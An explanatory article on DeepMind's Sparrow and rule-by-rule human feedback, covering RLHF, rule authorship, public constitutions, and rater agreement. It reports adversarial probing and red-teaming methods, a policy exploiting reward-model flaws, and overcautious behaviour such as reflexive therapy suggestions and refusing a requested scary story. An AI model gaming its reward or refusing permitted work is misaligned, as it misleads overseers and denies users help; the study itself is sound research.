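# Judging dialogue rule by rule: separate natural-language rules as human feedback for language-model agents

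## Why ask raters about separate rules instead of overall quality?

A dialogue agent is a language model adapted to hold a conversation, usually to answer questions or help with tasks. Developers shape its behaviour largely by asking people to judge its replies, then training it to produce more of the kind they approve of. Usually, a paid rater compares two or more replies and picks the best one overall. The alternative is to write a list of short rules in plain language, such as "Do not offer financial advice", and ask raters about each one separately. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese et al., 2022) sets out this second approach in full for Sparrow, a research system from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

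### How an overall verdict becomes a training signal

On its own, a language model only continues text. It assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of one) based on the text so far, draws one, and repeats. The easiest way to turn such a model into an agent is to prompt it. The developer puts a few sample conversations before the user's message, and the model continues in the same manner. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) used a prompt of 4,600 words with 14 invented conversations. The prompted models often avoided harmful behaviour, even though none of the conversations showed a refusal. The team, at the AI company Anthropic, still expected prompting to have limits. A prompted model may only imitate text it has already read, and so may imply that it can book a flight when it can't. Sparrow also started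 from a prompted model, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla.

Improving a dialogue agent further requires a way to tell good replies from bad ones. Nobody can write a program that does this for open conversation, so developers ask people. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) describes the basic method, in which a person watches two short clips of an agent's behavior and picks the better one. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied it to text by having people choose the best of four continuations. They preferred comparisons to numerical scores because people in early trials struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had raters compare two replies at each turn of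 a conversation, which then continued from the reply they chose.

People can't judge replies in the quantities that training consumes. Ziegler and colleagues trained on two million sampled continuations per run, and for their style tasks they had good results from only 5,000 human comparisons. A reward model bridges the gap. It is a second model, usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer, which reads a context and a reply and outputs one number, the reward $r$. The number gets its meaning from a formula, the softmax, for the probability that a rater chooses reply $i$ from the replies on offer:

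$$P(i \text{ chosen}) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_j e^{r_j}}$$

With two replies, A and B, this reduces to

$$P(A \text{ chosen}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5. The formula predicts that raters will choose A about 73% of the time. Scores of 11.5 and 10.5 would give the same prediction, because only the difference matters. The 2017 paper compares this to chess, where the gap between two players' Elo ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other. Training adjusts the reward model so that it assigns high probability to the choices raters actually made. If a rater picks B in this example, which the model had given a 27% chance, training raises B's score and lowers A's without using the rater's reason for choosing B.

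The last step is reinforcement learning. The language model in training, known as the policy, writes a reply; the reward model scores it; an algorithm then makes high-scoring replies more probable. Without some restraint the policy can wander off into odd text that happens to score well, so developers subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

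Here $x$ is the context, $y$ the reply, $\pi$ the probability that the policy gives to that reply, $\rho$ the probability that the starting model gave to it, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. If training has made a reply ten times as likely, the logarithm is about 2.3, and with $\beta$ at 0.1 the reply loses 0.23 points of reward. The average of the logarithm over the policy's replies is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, so the penalty is commonly called the "KL penalty". *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons for using it: it discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps replies close to those on which the reward model learned to judge. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

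The penalty doesn't correct errors in the reward model. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, then trained a policy against one model and checked its progress with the other. The two models' scores agreed up to roughly 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used for training kept giving higher scores than the one used for checking, a sign that the policy was exploiting the training model's particular flaws. So it matters a good deal what information the raters' choices do and don't convey.

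### Agreement and AUC

The percentage of cases on which raters agree is a poor measure of how much they disagree, because guessing also produces some agreement. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. It equals $1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if the same labels were assigned at random. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance level. Suppose two raters judge whether the agent broke a rule, and they agree on 80% of dialogues and differ on 20%. If half of all their labels are "broken", they would differ on 50% by chance, and alpha is 0.6. If only a tenth of the labels are "broken", they would differ on just 18% by chance, and alpha is slightly below zero.

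AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures how well a classifier separates dialogues that break a rule from dialogues that follow it. It is the probability that a randomly picked violating dialogue gets a higher score than a randomly picked compliant one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. With three violating and four compliant dialogues there are twelve such pairs, so a classifier that orders nine of them correctly has an AUC of 0.75. AUC is well suited to rare violations. If one dialogue in twenty breaks a rule, a program that always answers "no violation" is right 95% of the time, but its AUC is 0.5.

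### What an overall verdict leaves out

A rater might compare two replies to a user who describes chest pain. One is warm and fluent and offers a diagnosis, while the other is curt and suggests seeing a doctor. If the rater picks the warm one, the training data record the choice but not the reason. The rater may have liked the tone and overlooked the diagnosis, wanted the diagnosis, or preferred the longer answer. The reward model has to infer what people care about from thousands of such choices, and it may infer the wrong thing.

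Ziegler and colleagues' summarising models became what the team called "smart copiers", which lifted whole sentences from the source text. Raters preferred the results even to summaries that people had written. The team thought this might be because copying is an easy way to be accurate, or because some raters were checking for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy, but they could not tell which from the raters' choices alone. Stiennon and colleagues had a milder problem. Their trained models wrote longer summaries, and raters' preference for them over the reference summaries dropped by about five percentage points after a correction for length. To find out what had improved, they had raters score coverage, accuracy and coherence separately on seven-point scales, and found the largest gain in coverage. They used the separate scores only for this analysis; the reward model had learned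 from overall choices. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022), which reports on a Google dialogue model of that name, also credits separate measures with "debuggability", because the team could find the replies that scored badly on one measure and design a remedy for them.

A single overall judgement also combines goals that can conflict. For example, an agent can be harmless but unhelpful if it refuses every request. Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained mainly on judgements of helpfulness did much worse than chance at predicting judgements of harmlessness, and vice versa. Training on both kinds of data largely fixed the reward model, but the two goals were still hard to balance. Some of their earlier policies recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure, which they attributed to too much optimisation for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness.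 Their raters also often preferred replies with dead web links, despite having been told that lying isn't helpful. In the Sparrow experiments, training on preference scores alone made raters like the agent's replies more, but it also made the agent break the rules more often. Glaese and colleagues suspect that many of the raters who compared replies had never worked on the rule tasks, and so chose rule-breaking replies without knowing it.

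Raters' instructions can also leave gaps. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* that when instructions are underspecified, annotators may fall back on personal biases, which can make the model overcautious or judgmental in tone. In one case at OpenAI, annotators ranked possible replies to requests that touched on self-harm, and some favoured replies that gave the phone number of a US suicide hotline, which is of no use to someone in another country. A model trained on these rankings would learn to give out the American number. Correcting such problems often means relabelling old data or buying new data. Mu and colleagues don't report how many annotators were involved, so the case shows how the problem can arise but not how common it is. A list of rules could have prevented it only if someone had thought of users abroad and written a rule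 for them.

Bai and colleagues mostly let raters decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" mean, because they thought human feedback was most valuable where people have intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to formalise. They hoped that a large and varied set of judgements would make up for looser checking. On average, raters agreed with the company's own researchers about 63% of the time, which Bai and colleagues called poor; choosing at random between the two replies would give 50%. Overall judgements can be more consistent than this. Stiennon and colleagues gave raters detailed instructions, regular feedback and a chat room for questions, and their raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Judging a summary of under 48 tokens is a narrower task than judging open conversation, so the figures aren't strictly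 comparable. Still, separate rules have to do better than overall judgements from well-instructed raters. They have a clear advantage in diagnosis, because overall judgements don't record which fault decided a rater's choice, even when all the raters agree.

### From three broad aims to separate rules

Developers had already been dividing the overall verdict into parts before Sparrow. Askell and colleagues proposed that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless, a division that many later papers adopted. They chose the three words partly because they are easy to remember, and they conceded that the criteria are "subtle and ambiguous" and that the best behaviour is a compromise between them. They also noted that what counts as harmful varies with the culture, the user and the occasion. A rater asked whether a reply is harmless must therefore still decide what counts as harm in that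 case.

Bai and colleagues kept part of this division when they collected data. In one task, raters asked for help and chose the more helpful and honest reply. In another, they tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful reply. The core dataset held about 44,000 comparisons from the first task and 42,000 from the second. The team then trained a single reward model on both sets, so each reply received only one overall score. Because raters in the second task chose the worse reply, the data contained many examples of what not to do but few good answers to bad requests, such as a reply that explains the problem and tries to talk the user out of it.

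LaMDA came closer to judging by rule. Google's team wrote a set of safety objectives, and raters answered yes, no or maybe to whether a reply violated each one. A reply earned a safety score of 1 if at least two of three raters answered "no" on every objective, and 0 otherwise. The model then learned to predict a single "unsafe" label, which was used to filter out candidate replies. A reply with a dangerous suggestion and one with an unfair generalisation both scored 0, so the training discarded the raters' detail about which objective a reply had violated. For quality, the team trained separate predictions of whether a reply was sensible, specific and interesting, and gave sensibleness three times the weight of each of the others when ranking replies.

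Sparrow's raters judged one rule at a time, and a reward model used the text of that rule and the dialogue to estimate the probability that the agent had broken it. Each of the 23 rules therefore had its own score when training began. Raters also chose the best reply overall, which measured helpfulness alongside the rules. Glaese and colleagues presented Sparrow as a test of the method. They had not tried to make the rule set complete, and they said it would need "substantial expansion and refinement before real-world usage".

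## Where do the rules come from, and who should write them?

Glaese and colleagues wanted Sparrow to be helpful, correct and harmless. They took these three aims from Askell and colleagues but replaced "honest" with "correct" because their methods did not address honesty directly. They then divided each aim into narrower requirements, which gave them 23 rules in six groups.

| Group | Rules | Example |
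|---|---|---|
| Stereotypes | 2 | "Do not use stereotypes or make any other harmful generalising statements" about groups |
| Hate and harassment | 5 | "Do not make statements which are threatening." |
| Self-anthropomorphism (posing as a person) | 4 | "Do not pretend to have a body" |
| Misinformation | 7 | "Do not claim to take any actions in the real world." |
| Helpfulness | 4 | "The agent should not repeat itself unnecessarily." |
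| General harm | 1 | "Do not make statements that could be considered harmful" |

The team based the four helpfulness rules on failures they saw in the prompted model. That approach didn't suit the harm rules, because the model rarely produced harmful language unless a user tried to provoke it. The team therefore wrote those rules from the research literature and then looked for conversations in which the model would break them. Their main source was *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, a 2021 catalogue by Laura Weidinger and colleagues. For hate and harassment they used the finer categories in *A unified taxonomy of harmful content*, by Banko, MacKeen and Ray (2020). An in-house legal expert helped word the rules on medical, legal and financial advice. The 2021 catalogue didn't mention conspiracy theories, so the team based that rule on Wikipedia's page about them.

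Two of the rules are deliberately broad. One forbids anything a rater could reasonably consider hateful or harassing, to cover plainly hateful remarks that fit none of the narrower rules in its group. The team added the other, a general harm rule, for an experiment that compared broad rules with specific ones. For the list as a whole, they chose representative requirements for an agent that answers questions, and included only those they could put into words and train for with human feedback.

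### What makes a rule judgeable

Each of Sparrow's raters might judge a rule about threats in one conversation and a rule about legal advice in the next, so the rules had to be short and each had to make sense on its own. The team also avoided umbrella terms such as "toxicity", which earlier researchers had found ambiguous. The same difficulty arises beyond chatbots. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, describe a significant gap between the high-level principles in international frameworks and concrete, verifiable requirements.

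A rule is also easier to apply if the rater can judge it from the conversation itself. One of Sparrow's rules requires statements that "could plausibly be true", which a rater can usually judge without research. Another allows only conclusions about the user that the dialogue supports. A rule against lying would be harder to apply, because a transcript can show that a statement is false without showing whether the system had better information.

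The team left out doxing, the publication of someone's private details, because they could not see how to formulate it as a rule. They don't explain the difficulty, but it may be that a rater who sees a street address in a reply can't tell from the transcript whether it belongs to a shop or to a person in hiding. Anthropic's list of principles for its Claude models avoids part of the problem by asking the judge to choose the response with "the least personal, private, or confidential information belonging to others". A judge can often tell which of two replies reveals more without knowing how much is too much, but the comparison doesn't help if both contain the address.

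The rule on medical advice shows how much wording matters. Suppose a developer starts with "be responsible about health", and a user says that their knee has hurt for a week and asks whether to rest it or exercise. Raters may disagree about whether a responsible agent would give its best answer or none. Sparrow's actual rule has four parts, each of which settles some disputes and leaves others open.

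| Wording | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "Do not give an impression of medical authority or expertise" | "Speaking as a physiotherapist" breaks the rule, even if the rest of the reply is harmless. | How confident can a reply sound before it gives that impression? |
| "and do not offer medical advice" | "Rest it for two weeks" breaks the rule, even if a doctor would say the same. | Is "people with sore knees often rest them" advice? |
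| "instead suggest asking a doctor" | A referral has to replace the advice, so adding "but check with a doctor" doesn't rescue the reply. | Does a refusal that never mentions a doctor break the rule? |
| "But it is ok to discuss general questions about biology and medicine" | An explanation of how cartilage wears down is acceptable. | Is it still general if the user has just described their own knee? |

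The second clause makes the biggest difference, because an attentive layperson can usually tell whether a reply contains advice, while judging whether the advice is good requires medical knowledge. The rule therefore forbids good advice along with bad, although the exception in the last clause reduces this problem. The financial rule has a similar exception, which allows general questions about investment.

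People may disagree about whether a rule's benefits justify its drawbacks. A company's lawyer may worry about liability, while a user who can't afford a doctor may prefer imperfect advice to being told to see one. Careful wording makes a rule easier to apply, but someone must first decide what it should forbid.

### A small circle of authors

Sparrow's developers at DeepMind chose its rules in consultation with domain and legal experts. They started from three values that other developers had proposed. Askell and colleagues had chosen "helpful, honest, and harmless" partly because the words seemed to capture most of "what we want from an aligned AI". *Desired behaviors*, a critical study of ethics in machine learning, calls this justification circular. It also points out that OpenAI, like DeepMind, adopted the three values, though it replaced honesty with "truthfulness".

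Individual rules have spread between companies too. Eleven consecutive principles in Anthropic's list cover the same topics as Sparrow's rules, and several match them almost word for word, including the medical rule and its exception. Reusing carefully drafted rules may be sensible, but it also means that a few people's choices can affect the users of several companies' products.

Raters also help write the rules, in effect, because they decide the cases that the wording leaves open. Sparrow's raters came from an online crowdwork platform. All lived in the UK, spoke English as their first language and had at least an undergraduate degree. In the pool, 81% were white and 61% were aged 25 to 44. They had to decide whether a remark was a microaggression, which the rule defines as a subtle expression of bias against "historically marginalised groups". We can't tell from a pool this uniform whether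 other people would have decided differently.

To study that question, Google researchers collected safety ratings of 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023, *DICES Dataset*). They recruited 123 raters in the United States, aiming for a balance of ages and ethnic groups, and dropped 19 for careless work. The remaining 104 each judged every conversation by answering 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy. A rater's overall verdict was "unsafe" if they answered "yes" to any question about a problem.

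In-house experts, whose job includes writing guidelines for raters, labelled the same conversations. Their label differed from the crowd's majority verdict in 34% of cases. The experts saw a problem that the majority did not in 30% of cases, and the reverse happened in only 4%. The experts were therefore stricter than most of the people they might hire to apply their guidelines. However, the sample deliberately mixed safe and unsafe conversations from adversarial tests, so disagreement could be much rarer in ordinary use.

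The findings on ethnicity are less clear. Latino raters agreed with one another most on a measure of reliability, but white raters agreed most, and multiracial raters least, when the team measured the share of raters who gave the most popular answer. Each group had only 13 to 25 members, and both measures concern agreement within a group, so neither shows that one group was more easily offended than another. Aroyo and colleagues also say that more work is needed to separate sincere disagreement from mistakes and badly designed questions. Their data do show that a majority label can hide a lot of disagreement, since a conversation would still be labeled "safe" if 45 of the 104 raters called it unsafe.

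### Asking communities

Glaese and colleagues wrote that more participation from users and affected groups would be "critical" for agents to be legitimate and meet their users' needs. Three of the Sparrow authors later worked on *STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), an attempt to provide that participation. The study held eight online focus groups with 44 people from four communities in the United States: women, Latinos, African Americans and Southeast Asians.

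Participants reacted to examples instead of drafting rules. Experts on abusive speech first listed themes for each community. The researchers then had one chatbot try to provoke another on those themes, and picked the exchanges whose acceptability seemed debatable. Participants rated each exchange, discussed it for part of a 90-minute session and rated it again. Two researchers turned the participants' comments into rules. For example, a comment that a reply "came off as judgmental and mean" became a rule against being rude or judgemental towards the user. The researchers merged similar rules, leaving 38, and outside experts checked that these were faithful to what participants had said.

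In one exchange, a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia asked about scholarships for a doctorate. The chatbot replied that after five years in industry the user was "no longer considered underprivileged". Participants objected that the chatbot had jumped to a conclusion and might discourage someone from applying. Several groups raised similar complaints, which led to a rule against assuming things about users that they have not stated. Sparrow's developers had already written almost the same rule based on the literature. Other results were specific to one community, such as the Latino groups' objection to the term "illegal aliens".

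Bergman and colleagues sorted the 38 rules into categories and compared them with the developers' rules for Sparrow, Claude and Meta's Llama 2. A rule could fall into more than one category.

| Share of category labels | STELA | Sparrow | Claude | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 10.6% | 37.5% | 30.5% | 73.3% |
| Impartial | 21.3% | 4.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Humble (few assumptions, admits uncertainty) | 12.8% | 4.2% | 4.9% | 0% |
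| Honest | 10.6% | 20.8% | 15.9% | 0% |

The researchers had removed the most toxic exchanges to protect participants, who therefore had little occasion to ask for a rule against threats. For this reason, the first row doesn't show that these communities care less about harm. The shares also count rules without measuring how important anyone thought they were. The demand for impartiality is better supported, since it came up in all the focus groups.

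Some of the community's rules would be hard for a rater to apply. One requires several perspectives on political questions and a clear note if one side has "a much stronger factual basis". To judge a reply against this rule, the rater would have to know the facts of the dispute, whereas Sparrow's medical rule doesn't require that kind of knowledge. Bergman and colleagues acknowledge this problem and leave open whether community rules reduce harm better than developers' rules do.

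The later paper *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) describes Samiksha, an evaluation for health chatbots that combines data from community members with the views of domain experts to decide how answers should be judged. This could help with a rule like Sparrow's, since it is unclear what patients and doctors would each count as advice.

### Asking the public

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, consulted far more people and trained a model on the result. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, collaborated on the project. They used Constitutional AI, in which a language model judges replies against a written list of principles called a constitution.

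The team recruited 1,002 American adults, representative of the population by age, gender, income and region, and screened out people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave and could add their own. They submitted 1,127, and 275 remained after the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and requests that a constitution couldn't fulfil, such as keeping up with the news.

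A simple majority vote would have let a large group overrule a small one. The researchers instead used an algorithm to sort participants by how similarly they voted, which produced two opinion groups, one nearly twice the size of the other. They then scored each statement $s$ by its "group-aware consensus":

$$\mathrm{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g \in G} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

The formula multiplies the estimated probabilities that a random member of each group $g$ agrees with the statement. If 95% of the larger group and 50% of a group half its size agree, 80% of all participants agree, but the score is only 0.475. The cut-off was 0.723, so even a statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other would just miss it, with a score of 0.72. The researchers chose this cut-off so that the public's list would contain 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's own, rather than to satisfy a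 principle of fairness. Matching the number of ideas made training more predictable and the two lists easier to compare.

The final public constitution had 75 principles and shared roughly half its concepts with Anthropic's. It put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. The STELA groups had also asked for impartiality, which is notable because the two studies used such different methods. The public list had no close match for the medical-advice rule, although the examples researchers gave participants at the start included "The AI should not act as if it is giving official professional advice". A broader statement, that AI should not give advice at all, won too little support to be included.

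The team trained one model on each list and kept everything else the same. The two models did equally well in tests of knowledge and mathematics. The public model had lower bias scores in all nine categories of a test that checks whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question doesn't give enough information. Raters found no significant difference in helpfulness. On harmlessness, the model trained on Anthropic's list scored 22 Elo points higher, a barely significant difference that corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons. Using the public's list therefore reduced performance only slightly. With a single model for each list, it is harder to say how much of the reduction in bias would recur in a second pair.

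None of these tests measured whether the models followed their principles. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this, and *C3AI* (2025), a study of how to write and evaluate constitutions, notes more generally that nobody had yet investigated how closely such models follow specific principles. The published examples suggest that a principle's wording can have effects the public might not intend. One public principle is to choose the response that is "least scary". When the researchers requested a very scary story about death, the public model refused, while the other model wrote one. The participants who voted for this principle may have had menacing chatbots in mind. An exception for scary stories on request, like the exceptions in Sparrow's rules, could have prevented the refusal.

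### Whose rule wins?

Public consultation can make a set of rules more legitimate. *Positive Alignment* (2026) describes it as a way to validate that a constitution reflects the judgement of the wider community instead of that of a small engineering team. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process still involves a kind of majority rule, in which principles favoured by most participants govern everyone. The consensus score partly reduces this problem, since it gives the smaller opinion group something close to a veto.

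A veto keeps disputed rules off the list without resolving the dispute. The researchers left out two statements that lacked consensus across the groups, one that the AI should put the common good above individual preferences and another that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare. The model will still face questions on which these values conflict, and Huang and colleagues accept that they left such trade-offs "up to the model". Even the principles that passed can conflict. One rules out helping with unlawful acts, and another favours the response most likely to go along with the user's questions "without filter".

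Bergman and colleagues also note that a community may want something that infringes other people's rights. They had their 38 rules reviewed against legal and human-rights standards by experts, who found some tensions. The researchers left the rules unchanged because the study was meant to record what participants wanted. They argue that deferring to experts may be "a necessary corrective" for a system in actual use. That would give the final decision back to the kind of people who wrote the developers' rules.

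Whoever makes that final decision has considerable power, because the method works for any rule. Glaese and colleagues acknowledge that it could enforce harmful rules "as easily as beneficial ones". A government could require the rule "Do not criticise the ministry". This rule meets every practical requirement for a Sparrow rule, because it is short, it makes sense on its own, and a rater could judge it from the transcript more easily than the rule on microaggressions.

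Glaese and colleagues say that to prevent such uses, developers must address who controls the rules, whether affected people share that control, and whether they can see which rules are in force. Making the rules visible is the easiest part. All 23 of Sparrow's rules are public, and *Alignment as Jurisprudence* argues that the public can understand and debate a written constitution more easily than the opaque choices of crowdworkers. Sharing control is much harder. In both STELA and Collective Constitutional AI, researchers decided which statements to merge, how to word them and which to leave out, and participants could not overrule them.

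## What do raters do, and does asking about one rule give better data?

In a task called adversarial probing, Sparrow's raters saw one rule, tried to get the agent to break it, and then recorded whether it had. In a separate task, they picked the best reply at each turn of a conversation without being shown a rule. Glaese and colleagues also tested whether asking about single rules produces better data than asking one broad question about harm.

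### Choosing the best reply

In the preference task, a rater saw an unfinished conversation and several candidates for the next turn. Sparrow could search Google and show a quoted passage beside its reply, so before seeing the candidates, the rater said whether the next reply called for a search. The rater then judged whether each candidate was plausible and whether its quoted passage supported it. If a candidate had no passage, the rater judged whether quoted facts could have supported it. After making these judgments, the rater chose the best reply, which became part of the conversation. A language model also wrote candidates for the user's turns, and raters chose the best of those in the same way.

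Raters could mark every candidate as bad, and in some rounds they could declare a tie. The team collected 49,861 comparisons. About two-thirds of these had four candidates, two written with a search and two without. The team also reused 23,412 comparisons from GopherCite, an earlier DeepMind system that answered single questions with quoted evidence.

The order of the questions affected raters' answers. When the team evaluated the trained agent, raters asked for evidence and Sparrow gave none in 7% of cases. In about half of those cases, the raters decided after reading the reply that evidence wouldn't help after all. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), a study of how the design of a labelling task affects the data, describes earlier work in which annotators labelled tweets for hate speech and offensive language. Their answers differed significantly depending on whether the two questions appeared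 on one screen or on separate screens. Splitting one judgement into many is therefore likely to change some answers.

### Trying to break one rule

In the probing task, each rater saw a rule, such as the one against making assumptions about the user. The rater was asked to pick a topic on which the agent might break that rule, then hold a "reasonable conversation" while steering the agent towards breaking it. For instance, a rater with the rule on financial advice might start with a general question about savings and then ask which fund to buy.

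Afterwards, the same rater marked on a five-point scale whether the agent had definitely broken the rule, probably broken it, probably followed it or definitely followed it, with "unsure" in the middle. The team then reduced the scale to "break" and "follow" and dropped the "unsure" answers. This gave a classifier a yes-or-no target, but it treated "probably" the same as "definitely" and removed the cases that raters found hardest.

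Another weakness of the usual procedure is that the person who decides whether the agent broke the rule has just spent several minutes trying to make it do so. That rater knows the conversation well but may want the attempt to have succeeded. To check such labels, someone else has to judge the conversation afresh. The team had other raters do this in a separate task, which supplied the agreement figures discussed below.

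Before seeing real data, raters completed five to ten practice tasks written by the researchers, and after each one they saw the correct answer and an explanation. For the preference and rating tasks, the researchers also wrote test items with a clear right answer and kept data only from raters who got at least 75% of them right. The probing task had simple questions about the instructions instead. These checks can catch people who haven't understood the task, but they don't show how well raters handle unclear cases.

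The team collected 14,576 probing dialogues and had each one rated for one or more rules. Together with some ratings of ordinary conversations, this gave 27,522 ratings for training the rule classifier. The ratings were spread very unevenly across the rules.

| Group | Ratings | Average per rule | Share of ratings that found a violation, by rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-anthropomorphism | 11,904 | 2,976 | 28–41% |
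| Misinformation | 7,564 | 1,081 | 8–27% |
| Helpfulness | 3,589 | 897 | 23–26% |
| General harm | 955 | 955 | 22% |
| Stereotypes | 1,061 | 531 | 10–14% |
| Hate and harassment | 2,449 | 490 | 9–15% |

The rule against claiming feelings or opinions had 4,302 ratings, while the rule against sexual aggression had 284. The last column is a poor guide to which rules are hardest for an agent to follow, because the dialogues came from many versions of the model as training progressed, and the team turned to the rules against more harmful behavior later. A low figure may therefore mean that raters were testing a better model.

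These percentages are also a poor guide to how often ordinary users would see a violation. Raters found one in 41% of the ratings for feelings and opinions, but many of them had steered the conversation towards that subject. The figure depends on how hard people try to make the agent break the rule and how good they are at it. Probing measures how easily someone can get an agent to break a rule, which is useful for judging its resistance to abuse. Estimating how often violations occur in normal use would require a sample of ordinary conversations.

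### Does a specific target help raters find violations?

Developers need examples of each kind of violation to train a classifier to recognise it. If raters choose their own targets, they may keep returning to the same few. Glaese and colleagues tested this with 1,078 dialogues. In 538 of them, raters tried to get the agent to break one specific rule. In the other 540, they tried to get it to break the general harm rule, which forbids anything that might count as harmful, to the user or otherwise. The instructions for this second group also listed the specific harm rules but didn't assign one as a target.

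The agent in these conversations was the prompted Chinchilla model, before any training on human judgements. For each dialogue, the team randomly chose either the usual prompt or a less safe one that made violations easier to elicit. Among other things, the less safe prompt left out a sample exchange in which the agent says it has no emotions.

New raters then judged all the dialogues against all the rules, with two independent answers for each rule and dialogue. To avoid fatigue, no rater judged more than five rules for the same dialogue. The team doesn't normally check every rule, because that takes tens of thousands of judgements. It was necessary here because someone who set out to elicit an insult might have elicited a stereotype instead, and the team could only compare the two groups if it checked for both.

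Raters assigned a specific rule to break were more likely to elicit a violation of that rule than raters who were trying to elicit harm in general. The difference was especially large for financial advice, probably because people trying to make a chatbot say something harmful think of insults and threats before investment tips, even when a list in front of them mentions both. Other people judged the results, so the finding doesn't depend on raters' reports of their own success.

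This finding concerns violations of the assigned rule, so it doesn't show that specific targets produce more harm overall. The general rule is also useful, because raters who pursued it sometimes found harms that the list had missed. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) used language models as the attackers and found that naming a risk more precisely didn't reliably make attacks more successful. But they measured whether the target model complied with harmful requests, not whether it broke an assigned rule.

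Later work with people supports the idea that instructions can direct a search. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) collected 8,360 dialogues from 225 red teamers, who deliberately look for a model's failures. The instructions for each dialogue gave the red teamer one rule from a safety policy, a level of aggressiveness, and a type of use, such as looking for information or entertainment. For rules on hate speech and stereotypes, the instructions also named a demographic group to target.

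The researchers then grouped these dialogues by subject, together with dialogues from two older collections that had used more open-ended instructions, one from Anthropic and one from a public event at the DEFCON hacker conference. Two of the resulting groups covered racism and bias about gender or race, the subjects that *STAR*'s instructions had stressed. These two groups contained about 42% of the *STAR* sample, 6% of Anthropic's and 3% of DEFCON's. The older collections were also uneven in the subjects they covered. Anthropic's red teamers often asked for help with malicious acts, and DEFCON's often tried to obtain passwords and personal data. However, the three projects tested different systems and the comparison relied on existing datasets, so it is weaker evidence than the Sparrow experiment.

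Weidinger and colleagues also included conversations that real users had flagged for bad system behavior. None of the red-teaming collections fully overlapped with these. Nearly a third of the flagged conversations were about advice and recommendations, compared with about 1% of the *STAR* sample. Another 13% concerned image analysis or software. *STAR* had no dialogues in that group, perhaps partly because the red teamers couldn't upload files. Developers can assign rules to fill the gaps they know about, but users will still run into problems that nobody thought to assign.

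### Does a narrower question produce more agreement?

The team compared how consistently raters answered broad and narrow questions about the same 1,078 dialogues. The broad question was about the general harm rule. For the narrow questions, the team merged the answers about specific rules into one label per dialogue, recording whether the agent had broken any of them. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.53 for the merged label (95% interval 0.47 to 0.59) and 0.37 for general harm (0.29 to 0.46).

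The gap is too large to be explained by chance in which dialogues the team sampled, and it has a plausible cause. A rater with a rule on legal advice only has to look for legal advice, without first deciding what counts as harm. A list of rules also makes raters consider problems they might otherwise overlook. But several features of the comparison could have widened the gap without any improvement in the raters' individual answers.

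First, merging can hide disagreement. Suppose one rater judges a remark to be an insult but not hateful, and another judges it to be hateful but not an insult. They disagree about both rules, but after merging they agree that the agent broke a rule. This is fine if a developer only wants to know whether something went wrong. But the rule classifier learns from the separate answers, and an alpha of 0.53 may overstate their reliability.

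Alpha also falls when violations are rarer, as the earlier example with two raters showed. *Measuring agreement among several raters*, a paper on the statistics of agreement, calls this the "prevalence paradox". Imagine that raters give conflicting answers for 15% of dialogues on both questions. If 20% of the merged labels are "broken", chance disagreement is $2 \times 0.20 \times 0.80 = 0.32$, so

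$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{0.15}{0.32} \approx 0.53$$

If only 14% of the answers about general harm are "broken", chance disagreement is about 0.24 and alpha falls to 0.38. These invented numbers are close to the real results, even though they assume that raters disagree equally often on both questions. Merging rules can only increase the number of dialogues counted as broken, compared with any single rule, so this effect is a real possibility. But we can't tell from the two alphas alone how much of the gap it explains.

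The labels also differ in how much work went into them. No rater judged more than five rules for a dialogue, so a merged label that covered the whole list must have combined answers from several people. The label for general harm needed only one. Combining several people's answers usually makes a measurement more reliable, whatever the question. The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard result in the theory of testing, estimates this effect for averaged scores. If single answers have reliability $\rho$, the average of $k$ people's answers has reliability

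$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

With $\rho = 0.37$ and two people, the result is 0.54. This is only a rough guide, because the team merged its labels by checking whether any rule was broken, not by averaging them. Still, it suggests that asking a second person the vague question might have improved agreement about as much as asking many specific questions. A fair comparison would give both methods the same number of judgements.

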